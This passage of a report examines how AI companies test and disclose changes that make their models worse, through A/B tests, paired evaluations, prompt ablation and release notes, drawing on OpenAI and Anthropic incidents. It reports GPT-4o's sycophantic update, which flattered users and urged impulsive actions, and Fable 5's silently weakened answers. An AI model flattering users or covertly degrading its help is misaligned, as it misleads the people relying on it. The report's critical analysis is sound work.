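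A false alarm delays the change, but it is worse for users if the company checks early, finds no significant loss and widens the change. After one day of the example, with 10,000 sessions per arm, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.4 percentage points either way, so a result of "no difference" is compatible with a loss more than twice as large as the one the fault causes. A sounder rule is to widen only when the data rule out a loss larger than a stated limit. For a limit of half a percentage point on the average, that again takes about 150,000 sessions per arm, which is a strong reason to set limits for particular segments as well.

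Large companies also run many experiments at once. If two experiments each assign 1% of users independently, only one user in 10,000 gets both changes. The company could approve each change separately and then ship a combination that almost nobody had tried. Anthropic had a different form of this problem when two unrelated experiments made the pruning bug harder to reproduce. A company can run experiments on the same part of the product in separate groups of users, or test the combination in its own group before releasing both changes. It cannot do this for every pair, so it has to guess which changes might interact.

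### The update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The update had passed its A/B test, but it made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The update changed the model's weights and was not meant to save computation, but it is relevant here because OpenAI had used most of the safeguards that Anthropic promised a year later.

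OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company ran offline evaluations of a model, had experts try it, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the test seemed to like the model, but some of the experts said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the experts' unease and released the model.

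The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and notes that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. Its A/B tests also relied on these ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the same kind of approval that training had rewarded. A larger test would probably have produced the same favorable result with a smaller margin of error.

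The full rollout started on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day, which left no time to pause at a partial release. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from that week, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the statement "relatively thin" and quoted its admission that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

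OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which users could opt in to try a model before launch. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, but it now promised to announce subtle updates too, along with their known limitations. That promise goes further than Anthropic's later promise to explain its product decisions. But OpenAI's wording covers updates to "the models in ChatGPT", and a company could argue that lowering a default effort level doesn't update a model.

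### When "high" became 10

In August 2026 a developer who posts on X as argofowl reported that Anthropic was experimenting with the effort scale in Claude Code, and that in some sessions with Claude Fable 5, "high" now stood for 10 on a remapped numerical scale. BriefTea's *Why Claude AI's 'high effort' now feels 'low'* (2026) says that "high" performed like the old "low" for some users, and that the experiment affected only Claude Code versions 2.1.236 and later and did not affect Opus 5. *Anthropic Quietly Moving the Goalposts Again* (claudenews, 2026), a comment on the developer's post, says the change came from Anthropic's servers "with no obvious changelog note". It treats the developer's report as plausible but unconfirmed.

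Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic replied that the number means nothing on its own and that the company's evaluations had shown no loss.

He is right about the number. In March, "medium" on Opus 4.6 stood for 85, according to the forum post in which bcherny explained that default. A drop to 10 on the same scale would be drastic, but on a new scale the model could think for as long at 10 as it did before. The relevant comparison is how many tokens the model uses and how many tasks it solves at "high" under each scale. BriefTea's claim that "high" performed like "low" addresses this kind of behavior but includes no measurements.

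The evaluations are harder to judge, because "no loss" can mean that the tasks were too easy to reveal a loss. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, ran one mid-tier model at low, medium and high effort on a coding exercise with eight planted faults and on ten mathematics problems. All eighteen runs got full marks, and Saxton found no difference except in time. Saxton rightly concludes that such small tasks don't show how a model handles long, hard work. Anthropic's own evaluations had also shown no loss for several weeks before it released the word limits in April. Shihipar may well have been correct about the effort scale, but outsiders can't tell without knowing the tasks, the scores and the margin of error.

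Even if average quality stayed the same, running the experiment unannounced caused problems for developers. As claudenews points out, they expect "high" to mean about what it meant yesterday, and when their results change they look for the fault in their own code. The experiment may have been the kind of gradual, measured release that Anthropic had promised in April, but to developers it looked like a secret downgrade.

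### What to tell people in the experiment

During any staged rollout, people who pay the same price get different products, often without knowing it. The justification is that a small first stage limits the harm from a fault. The hypothetical fault above would cause about 5,000 extra failed tasks a day if the company released the change to everyone at once, but only about 50 a day in a 1% canary. This argument gets weaker as the share of users in the test grows and the test goes on longer, and it doesn't show that the company has to keep the test secret.

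A company can tell users about a test and still compare the two arms fairly if it gives both the same message, for example that it is testing a change to reasoning effort this month and that any user may be in the test. The usual argument for secrecy is that notice would bias the results, because users who hear that the model is using less reasoning will look for mistakes and find them. This distorts ratings and retries, though it has less effect on whether a program passes its tests. Giving both groups the same message avoids most of this bias because they then have the same suspicions.

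Notice is more useful if people can decline the change. When Anthropic lowered the default in March, it showed a dialog that let users opt out, and bcherny cited a principle of not changing settings on users' behalf. Opt-outs bias an A/B test because the people the change hurts most are likely to opt out, and those who remain will look content. Analysts avoid this bias by counting everyone in the arm to which they were first assigned. The people who opted out then dilute the measured effect, so the test needs more sessions.

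Opt-in testing, such as OpenAI's alpha phase, respects users' choices the most. It suits changes that the company already expects to make some answers worse. It is worse at finding rare faults because it covers fewer sessions and volunteers tend to be enthusiasts whose habits differ from other users'. Random assignment among the volunteers keeps the comparison fair, but the results apply only to people like them.

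A company can instead run the test quietly and publish the details afterwards. This gives the cleanest measurement but doesn't help users who lose time to a fault during the test. It also relies on the company to publish tests that went badly and describe them accurately, which outsiders have trouble checking. In April 2026 Anthropic's head of growth said that a pricing test covered about 2% of new signups. Willison doubted the figure because everyone he had talked to was seeing the new prices. There may be an innocent explanation, but only Anthropic had the records needed to check the figure.

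For changes that trade intelligence for speed or cost, giving both arms a general notice and a way to keep the old setting seems worth the small loss of precision. The company could also record a coded label for the assigned version in each session's log, then publish the key with the results when the test ends. Users would not know their arm during the test, but a developer whose tool had suddenly changed could later find out whether the experiment was the cause.

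## Testing a change before release

An evaluation is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A company can run one on the old and new versions of a product before any customer receives the change, so a bad result harms nobody. It can also give both versions the same tasks, which it can't do with live traffic. But an evaluation reveals only the faults that its tasks trigger, and it needs many tasks to distinguish a small drop in performance from chance. In April 2026 Anthropic promised a broader suite of evaluations for Claude Code but didn't describe it. The faults it had just explained suggest what such a suite would need.

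### What a narrow suite leaves out

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes capability suites, whose tasks the agent still often fails, from regression suites, whose tasks it should almost always pass. A falling score on a regression suite means something has broken. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks from real failures, because early changes to a product tend to have large effects. Claude Code is well past that stage, and its recent losses were either small or limited to certain kinds of sessions.

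A task can test a change only if it makes the changed part of the product run. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a task meant to measure the value of a tool. The agent worked for 41 turns without calling the tool, so Jarmak dropped the task from the comparison. Ordinary coding tasks have the same defect when used to test how a product handles memory. Anthropic recommends starting every trial from a clean environment because leftover files can distort the score, but this also means that no trial tests a session resumed after a break. Adding more such tasks would not have caught the pruning bug, which appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. A broader suite would load saved sessions, move the clock forward and ask follow-up questions that depend on the model's earlier reasoning.

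A test suite also needs tasks that involve long sessions. When a conversation nearly fills the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), OpenAI's coding agent Codex has the model summarize it and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that performance in OpenAI's evaluations fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. OpenAI later gave Codex a smaller window, which makes compaction more frequent, according to *OpenAI's Codex Context Cut Puts Enterprise AI Coding Workflows on Notice*. A suite containing only short tasks would not detect a loss in performance from that change.

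The choice of tasks can also make a change look better than it is. Anthropic's first evaluations for Claude Code covered narrow qualities such as concision, on which a word limit should score well. The test suite therefore needs tasks on which brevity lowers performance. It also has to run on every model that receives the change. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026) reports the effect of removing one instruction from the prompt of an agent that assigns diagnosis codes to medical notes. On common codes, Opus 4.6's score barely changed (0.318 to 0.316, where 1 is perfect), while GPT-5.2's fell from 0.322 to 0.091.

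Tests have to run on the same build and settings that customers use. Anthropic missed the pruning bug even when it tested external builds, because one of its own experiments was hiding the bug. A company that controls behavior with switches on its servers has to match customers' switch settings in its tests, as well as the version number.

### How many tasks a small loss takes

Suppose a change lowers the success rate from 60% to 57%, and the company again wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a loss of that size. If it runs the two versions on separate sets of tasks, it needs about 4,200 tasks per version, using the same formula as for comparing two groups of live sessions. The number is so high partly because one set may happen to contain harder tasks.

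A paired comparison removes this problem by running both versions on the same tasks. Most tasks then have the same outcome twice, and only those that flip between success and failure carry information about the change. If *f* is the share of tasks that flip and *d* is the fall in the success rate, the number of tasks needed is roughly

7.84 × *f* / *d*²

A task scores −1 if it passes before the change and fails after it, +1 if it fails before and passes after, and 0 if the result stays the same. The average score over *n* tasks has a standard error of about √(*f*/*n*), where *f* is the fraction of tasks whose result changes. For an 80% chance of detecting a loss, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the loss has to be 2.8 standard errors. If 10% of tasks change result, detecting a three-point loss takes 2.8² × 0.10 / 0.03², or about 870 tasks.

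A company with only 200 tasks would usually miss it:

| Suite | Chance of detecting a three-point loss | Loss it detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 separate tasks per version | 9% | 14 points |
| 200 shared tasks | 27% | 6 points |
| 870 shared tasks | 80% | 3 points |

With 200 shared tasks, the company should expect about 20 flips, 13 to failure and 7 to success. A fair coin tossed 20 times splits at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time. The result becomes significant only at 15 to 5, a measured loss of five points. Smaller suites can detect only larger changes. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that a paired test needs at least six flips, all in the same direction, so a 60-task suite cannot detect a change smaller than ten points.

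The 10% figure may be too low for agents, whose results vary even when nothing has changed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyzed 60,000 agent runs on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. If 20% of tasks flip, the number of tasks needed rises from 870 to about 1,740. Running each task several times reduces this noise. Jarmak measured a lead of 0.054 for one configuration over another on a five-task test, then ran every task three times and found that the lead shrank to 0.0035.

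Testing more kinds of session and more models raises the cost. A suite that covers five kinds of session on two models makes ten comparisons, and *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of tasks required. Dividing the 5% error rate among the ten comparisons raises the number of tasks needed for each from 870 to about 1,480, or 29,600 runs in all. At $1.24 a run, the average that Sun and colleagues measured for GPT-5.6-sol at xhigh effort on SWE-Bench Pro, the runs would cost about $37,000. A large AI company can easily afford this, but writing 7,400 good tasks is harder.

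### A test built to detect decline

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon wanted to know whether methods for running a model more cheaply had made it less accurate. In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), they adapted a paired test that Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. They count the tasks that flip from success to failure after the change, and those that flip from failure to success. If the change did no harm, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so they calculate how often a fair coin, tossed once per flip, would give at least as many flips to failure as they observed. Because they test only for declines, the example needs about 690 tasks instead of 870.

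Researchers tried the test on several open models with up to 25,282 benchmark questions. Rerunning the same model, or moving it to different hardware or software, flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of answers, and the test correctly raised no alarm. Compressing the weights of Llama-3.1 8B to four bits lowered accuracy by 1.73 percentage points, which the test flagged with near certainty. It also flagged a 0.79-point loss from doing part of the computation in 8 bits, which flipped 9.0% of answers. Another 8-bit version flipped almost as many answers, 8.7%, but lost no accuracy, so the number of changed answers is a poor measure of harm.

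Kübler and colleagues say they can confidently detect a loss of 0.3%, which slightly overstates their evidence. For the 70-billion-weight model behind this claim, the test on all questions together gave a 2.5% probability that chance alone would produce so large a loss. But they raise an alarm if the probability from any of three tests falls below 5%, and a strict correction for using three tests would lower that threshold to 1.7%. Using more than one test helps because a loss on a single benchmark can disappear in the total. One compressed model lost only 0.11 points overall, which could easily be chance, but the test for the worst single benchmark flagged it.

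They also suggest removing questions that are unlikely to flip. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, 5,604 of 12,032 questions gave the same outcome in all ten slightly randomized runs of the original model. Dropping them nearly halved the work and kept 89% of the flips from the 8-bit change. This makes sense for detecting a slight loss of accuracy, but a company shouldn't apply it to a regression suite, because a newly broken feature shows up in tasks that the agent had always completed.

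The company still needs a rule for what blocks a release. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes declaring a regression only if the drop is statistically significant and exceeds a preset minimum. This avoids blocking releases over trivial losses. However, if the company tested on its 200 shared tasks and treated every other result as a pass, it would ship the three-point loss about three times in four.

### Removing the prompt one line at a time

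Anthropic traced part of its April problem by ablation. In this method, engineers run the suite with the full system prompt, then rerun the same tasks with each line removed in turn, restoring it before removing the next. *Arbiter* (2026) gives the length of Claude Code's prompt as 1,490 lines, compared with 298 for Codex and 245 for Google's Gemini CLI. At 870 tasks per line, testing every line of Claude Code's prompt would take about 1.3 million runs for each model.

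Even a full pass can mislead, because lines interact. Suppose two lines, A and B, produce these success rates:

| | Neither line | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only in combination | 60% | 60% | 60% | 57% |
| Either line does all the harm | 60% | 57% | 57% | 57% |

If two prompt lines, A and B, do harm only in combination, deleting either one restores the full score, so each seems responsible for the whole loss. An engineer who tested line A before anyone added line B would have found nothing wrong. Something like this may have happened in April, since Anthropic said that its word limits did harm in combination with other prompt changes. If either line alone is enough to cause the whole loss, deleting just one changes nothing, so both seem harmless. Engineers would have to delete both to find the problem, and 1,490 lines make 1.1 million pairs. Jarmak treats an ablation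 result as valid only for the configuration tested and suggests trying combinations of a few components when the budget allows.

Deleting a line also shortens the text, which can help by itself. In *VibeMemBench* (2026), researchers gave coding agents records of earlier work, then deleted lines they suspected of confusing the agents. This raised the average number of successes in four attempts at each task by 0.60. Deleting the same number of other lines at random raised it by 0.48, so the researchers attributed the harm to the amount of text. An ablation needs this kind of control before testers can attribute harm to the wording.

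An average can also hide that an instruction fixes some tasks and breaks others, so *The Regression Tax* (2026) separately counts the gains and regressions from adding written instructions to an agent. Ablation is safest when used to find the cause of a loss. To decide whether to release a prompt, a company should compare the complete new prompt with the complete old one.

### Three faults on Anthropic's servers in 2025

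Anthropic had a similar failure earlier, in August and early September 2025, when three faults in the systems that run its models made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains the faults.

The first problem began on August 5, when Anthropic misrouted about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an unreleased, longer context window. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributes traffic made the problem much worse. At the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and some were affected much more than others because their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. An Anthropic notice that Willison quoted on September 9 mentioned "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, which was accurate but gave little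 idea of how many people had received bad answers.

The other two faults began in late August, and Anthropic did not say what share of requests either one affected. The first was a configuration error that sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable, so a question in English might get an answer with Thai characters in it, or code might contain obvious syntax errors. The second appeared when new code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug, which sometimes made the server discard the most probable token. A workaround had hidden the bug since December 2024. Anthropic confirmed this fault on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two other models.

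Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. If misrouting lowered success from 60% to 50% on the affected requests, the average success rate would at first have fallen by only 0.08 percentage points. Detecting that drop would take about 1.2 million tasks if 10% of them switched between passing and failing across the two runs. A test that sent the same tasks to each type of server would have needed far fewer. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change.

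Anthropic promised to develop evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, run them continuously on its production systems, and build better tools for investigating complaints. Events the next spring suggest that this work was useful but too narrow. In April 2026 Anthropic said it had immediately confirmed that the API and the servers behind it were unaffected. But the new faults were in the product layer, and its evaluations again failed to reproduce them at first. In both years the company had trouble telling early complaints from normal variation in feedback, and credited users' specific reports with helping it find the causes.

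### How OpenAI investigated Codex

OpenAI received a growing number of complaints about Codex around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model in September 2025. It found no problem in its own use of Codex or in its main product figures, but it assigned a group of engineers to propose explanations and test them one by one.

Tibo describes how OpenAI first reduced the number of things that could differ between setups. It moved all its employees to the same setup as outside users during the investigation and removed more than 60 of the switches that control features. It also changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that ran it. Six months later, Anthropic promised only to move a larger share of its staff to the public build.

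The team then ran evaluations on each type of hardware, on every version of the Codex command-line tool from 0.40 onward, and on two months of prompt changes. It used statistical models to test whether these factors were linked to user retention. Engineers also compared the raw tokens that reached the model over several months and found two extra newline characters, which they judged harmless.

OpenAI found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. In less than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in how the system restricted the model's choice of tokens made the model switch languages mid-sentence. Compaction had become more common and was hurting long conversations, and users were connecting more outside tools. OpenAI's method was more systematic than anything Anthropic has described, particularly in separating results by hardware and version. But Tibo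 gives no task counts or scores for the evaluations OpenAI used to clear the prompt changes, so outsiders can't tell how large a loss those evaluations could have missed.

### When a weaker model made no visible difference

Even an accurate measurement of a drop in benchmark score does not show how much work users lose. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied this using the June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5. The model's main substitute, Opus 4.8, scores 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

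Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 throughout, and measured the share of their pull requests (proposed code changes) that were merged within seven days. Comparing the two groups over the same dates, Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised this share by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five other model upgrades in 2026, the merge rate of developers who switched changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2).

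A loss of 11 benchmark points produced no clear loss of merged work. Hua's preferred explanation is that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model can already do. If that is right, neither a company nor its critics can assume that a 3% drop on an evaluation means a similar loss for customers. The drop may do almost no harm to routine work but seriously harm the few people who depend on the model for difficult problems.

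The study is much weaker evidence that downgrades are harmless. Developers merged more than 90% of their requests in every phase, which left little room for improvement. During the withdrawal about 8% went unmerged, so a true effect of 4.3 points would mean that developers could have merged about half of those with Fable 5. In a sample of 2,019 requests, the developers who opened them had merged 95% themselves, usually with no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows that the developer accepted the code but is little evidence of its quality. Hua could also identify the model only when the request's description named it, which was true of about 1% of merged Claude Code requests.

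One of the five upgrades shows how little merge rates can reveal about a known fault. Developers who moved to Opus 4.7 in April switched during the week when Claude Code's word limits were in force, and their merge rate fell by 4.1 points. Hua mentions the limits as a possible reason, but the interval runs from −9.7 to +1.6, and the comparison group was using Sonnet 4.6, which had the same limits. Hua estimates that detecting a three-point change in a single upgrade takes between 650 and 1,500 developers who switched, and this upgrade had 115.

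## Telling users about a change

A company that tests a change properly knows, before shipping it, roughly how much worse some answers will get. Users find out only if the company tells them or they notice the worse answers themselves. A company can tell them in several ways, which differ in who gets the information, when they get it and what they can do with it.

| Form | Who sees it | When | What it allows |
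|---|---|---|---|
| Release notes | People who go looking | On the day, or weeks later | Matching a drop in results to a date |
| Notice inside the product | Nearly everyone who opens the product | At next use | Switching back at once, if the notice includes a button |
| Advance notice | Depends on the channel | Days or months ahead | Testing, objecting or moving work elsewhere |
| Label on each answer | Anyone who checks the answer | Every time | Spotting a different model or setting and asking again |
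| Published system prompt | Mostly developers and researchers | With each new version | Comparing the old and new wording |
| Version pinning | Mostly API customers | Before and during the change | Staying on a fixed version until the provider retires it |

Release notes take a company little effort to write, but users easily miss them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* has eleven entries for the first three months of 2026, and probably few ChatGPT users have read them all. The notes are still useful as a record. If the company logs every change, a developer whose results got worse on a Tuesday can check whether anything changed on Monday. OpenAI does not log every change. One of its employees wrote in an online discussion in February 2026 that the company tries to be transparent but that "not every small change gets logged here".

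A notice inside the product reaches far more people, but most Claude Code users who saw the March 2026 dialog about lower effort kept the new default.

Advance notice matters most when people have built habits or software around the old behavior. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning when it launched GPT-5. Willison quoted a user who had relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration and emotional nuance and didn't need a better coding model. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back and later gave about two weeks' notice before retiring it in February 2026. In May it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. Advance notice also gives a company time to reconsider. In October 2026 OpenAI canceled a reduction it had announced to its Pro 200 plan, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

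A label on an answer tells users only which model produced it. After users complained about GPT-5's automatic choice of model, OpenAI let them see which model had answered by hovering over the "Regenerate" button, The Decoder reported. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues for such labels on grounds that should also appeal to providers, since people who can see that the basic model handled a hard question well may stop asking for the expensive one.

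A published system prompt gives readers the exact wording. If Anthropic had published every version of Claude Code's prompt with the changes marked, a reader could have found the two word limits on the day they shipped in April 2026, though the prompts would not have shown the 3% drop. OpenAI's entry for January 22, 2026 gives only the purpose of a new system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant, which was to make the model more conversational. Even a full prompt would leave out the effort level, the routing rules and how the server handles memory.

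### What a notice should contain

An adequate notice includes what changed, when the change took effect, who is affected, how much it affected answers in tests, why the company made it and how to undo it. The date and the affected group help users judge whether the change could have caused a problem they noticed. For example, a Team subscriber who learns that a change applies only to individual plans can go back to looking for the bug in their own code.

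Companies most often leave out the measured effect of a change, though not always. When OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's voice mode in June 2025, it warned that its tests had found occasional minor drops in audio quality, including odd variations in tone and pitch. The warning included no figures, but it gave users an explanation if they heard a strange voice.

A notice for a lower default effort level could look like this (the product and the figures are invented):

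> **Default effort changes to medium on March 9**
>
> From 10:00 UTC on March 9, our coding tool will use medium reasoning effort by default instead of high. This affects Pro and Max subscribers who have never chosen a level. It does not affect API customers. In our tests on 870 coding tasks, the tool completed 60% at high effort and 57% at medium. The true loss is probably between 0.9 and 5.1 percentage points. The loss was largest on bugs that span several files. The typical wait fell from 50 seconds to 30. Many of you told us the waits were too long. The change also lowers our costs. You can stay on high effort by clicking "Keep high" or typing `/effort high` at any time. We will not change a level you have chosen.

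The range for the loss is calculated from the number of tasks, assuming that one in ten changes result between the two levels. It shows readers that the loss might be trivial or serious. The sentence about costs belongs in the dialog even if saving money was not the aim, because readers will suspect that it was and because almost any cut in thinking lowers costs. The company should put the same text in its release notes, where people who dismissed the dialog can find it later.

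### When ChatGPT stopped choosing for free users

Soon after GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its automatic router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*).

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed the router for users of the Free plan and the $5-a-month Go plan. They then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in the series, unless they selected Thinking. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. If free users went back to choosing reasoning models as rarely as they did before the router, their use of reasoning would have fallen by at least six-sevenths. That is a guess, because Altman's figures date from the router's launch and some people may have learned to pick Thinking since then.

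OpenAI announced the change in its release notes, and Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default* describes that note as the only official announcement. A copy on Devicebase shows that the note came at the end of a long entry about the launch of GPT-5.2. In it, OpenAI explained what had changed, which plans were affected, and how to select reasoning manually, but not how much worse the answers to hard questions might be.

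OpenAI said it made the change "to maximize choice". This is hard to accept, because free users could already select Thinking, and the change removed the option of letting ChatGPT decide. OpenAI later told WIRED, more believably, that feedback showed these users preferred the standard chat experience. *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT's Model Router System for Most Users* (AI News, 2025), a repost of WIRED's report, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the router had reduced the number of daily users. Gizmodo interpreted the change as a way to save money that depended on people not checking which model they were using. These explanations are broadly compatible, since a reasoning model costs more and takes longer to respond.

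The note's remedy, selecting Thinking manually, also restored only part of what people had lost. Users had to recognize which questions needed Thinking, and the router existed because most of them couldn't. OpenAI could have kept the router running in the background and put a "Try Thinking" button beside answers to the questions it would have rerouted. That would have cost little and reached exactly the people affected.

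The router had also been sending messages that showed signs of psychological distress to models that OpenAI considered better at handling them. The company justified the removal by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety benchmarks, but it did not mention in the note that the removal would stop this rerouting.

### Less thinking under the same name

OpenAI had handled an earlier cut better. In September 2025 it gave paying ChatGPT users a control for how long GPT-5 thinks. The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT just got a new ‘thinking’ control* lists "Standard" as the new default and "Extended" as the old default for Plus users. Anyone who read the announcement knew that the default thinking time had been reduced and how to restore it.

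On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 at the Standard level and at Light, a faster level for Pro users. By mistake, it also shortened Extended. On February 3 it made another small cut to Standard, and on February 4 it restored Extended and published a note covering all these changes. Users had gone 25 days without an explanation. During that time, Extended gave less thinking than it should have, both to people who had already chosen it and to anyone who switched to it to make up for the lower default.

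In the note, OpenAI gave the dates and said it made the change because it had seen users prefer faster responses. It did not give the old and new thinking times or any effect on accuracy.

An OpenAI employee added in the online discussion that the aim was "purely making the product experience better" and that cost "was not a goal here". The employee, who had also found the waits too long, acknowledged that OpenAI restored Extended only after users pointed out the fault. The stated motive is plausible, since many people had complained about slowness, but outsiders can't check it, and the change reduced OpenAI's computing costs regardless of intent. Subscribers would have found figures for thinking time and accuracy more useful than an assurance about intentions.

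A label on each answer that gave only the model and the level would not have exposed the mistake, because it would have read "GPT-5.2 Thinking, Extended" both before and after January 10. The word "high" posed the same problem during the unannounced experiment with Claude Code's effort scale in August 2026. A useful label therefore also gives an amount, such as the number of reasoning tokens. A single count means little because questions differ, but a user who records a few hundred can see if the average falls.

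### Limits that Fable 5 users could not see

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately made the model worse at helping people build frontier language models. It did this to stop competitors from using Claude to build their own, not to make the model faster or cheaper. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the relevant passage from the system card, the technical report that Anthropic publishes with a model. Fable 5 would still answer requests about, for example, training a model across many machines, but Anthropic would weaken the answers by modifying the prompt or adjusting the model's behavior, without telling the user.

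Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). For requests about cybersecurity and biology, it instead switched users to a less powerful model and notified them.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that Anthropic disclosed the practice on page 13 of the system card. But a researcher who had read that page still couldn't tell whether a poor answer reflected the model's ability or Anthropic's interference. Knowing about the policy gave the researcher reason to distrust every weak answer about machine learning, including the great majority that Anthropic had not altered. When a change affects only a few requests, users need a notice on the affected answers as well as a general one.

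Anthropic's published reason was that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms, and that enforcing the rule through safeguards "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". This explains why Anthropic limited the answers but not why it hid the limits. It probably hid them because a restriction is harder to get around when people can't see it.

People protested immediately, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling". Within about two days Anthropic apologized, said it would make the safeguards visible, and admitted that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It had used the same phrase in April about Claude Code's lower default. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Telling people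 about a limit lets them argue over whether it should exist.

### Staying on the old version

Version pinning lets customers stay on a fixed version of a model or configuration. It protects them more than a notice does, because they decide when to change. OpenAI's API offers some model names that stay on one version and others that move to the latest. An update to GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 reached developers through the name "gpt-5.2-chat-latest", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). Developers who use this kind of name get each new version as it arrives, whether or not they have tested it.

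The OpenAI employee said the company does not change a model's weights or behavior in the API, apart from bugs, small random variation between machines, and model names that are meant to point to different versions over time. The employee did not extend this to ChatGPT or the Codex command-line tool, where OpenAI may change system prompts, tools and default thinking times or run A/B tests. The most subscribers can do is choose an older model while it is still available.

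Pinning the model alone would not have protected Claude Code users in March and April 2026. They would also have had to pin the program version and set the effort level themselves, and even then Anthropic could have changed the switches it controls from its servers. Pinning the program version also risks missing repairs. A user who had pinned a version from early April would have kept the pruning bug after Anthropic fixed it.

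Old versions take up chips that a provider could use for newer ones, so customers can pin a version only for a limited time. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, it moved existing conversations to newer models. Pinning is most valuable for giving a customer time to test both versions on its own tasks and switch when the new one's results are acceptable. This testing takes weeks, so 90 days' notice is much more useful than two weeks'.

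### How companies score on reporting changes

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. All 13 got the point for publishing a change log, one of only four indicators that every company met. Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI did not disclose a versioning protocol, the rules for how they name, update and retire versions. Wan and colleagues say this can make it hard for developers to know that they are using the right version.

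The change log is one of eight indicators about how companies release models. Google met seven of them, Anthropic six and OpenAI five. Companies averaged 69% on this group, compared with about 41% on the whole index. The overall average was 58% a year earlier, but the researchers had since replaced more than half of the indicators and made others stricter, so the fall does not only reflect changes in company behavior.

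A perfect result on change logs shows only that the logs exist. A company gets the same point for a complete log as for one that omits half of its changes. OpenAI got the point and later took 25 days to record a cut in thinking time. The indicator for system prompts is similarly lenient, since a company needs to disclose the default prompt for only one of its distribution channels. Another indicator is more relevant to the concern about cheaper models. It covers whether a company discloses the quantization of the model it serves through its five main channels. The index would be a better measure of honesty toward users if the researchers checked how soon, and in how much detail, each company had logged changes that have since come to light.

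### Reasons for telling users less

The most practical objection is that users would get too many notices. A large provider may adjust prompts and settings every few days, and users who get a dialog each time will learn to close it without reading. This is a good reason to interrupt users only when a change makes the product measurably worse at the tasks they do, or when they have to make a choice. It doesn't justify leaving any change out of the log, since people see the log only if they open it.

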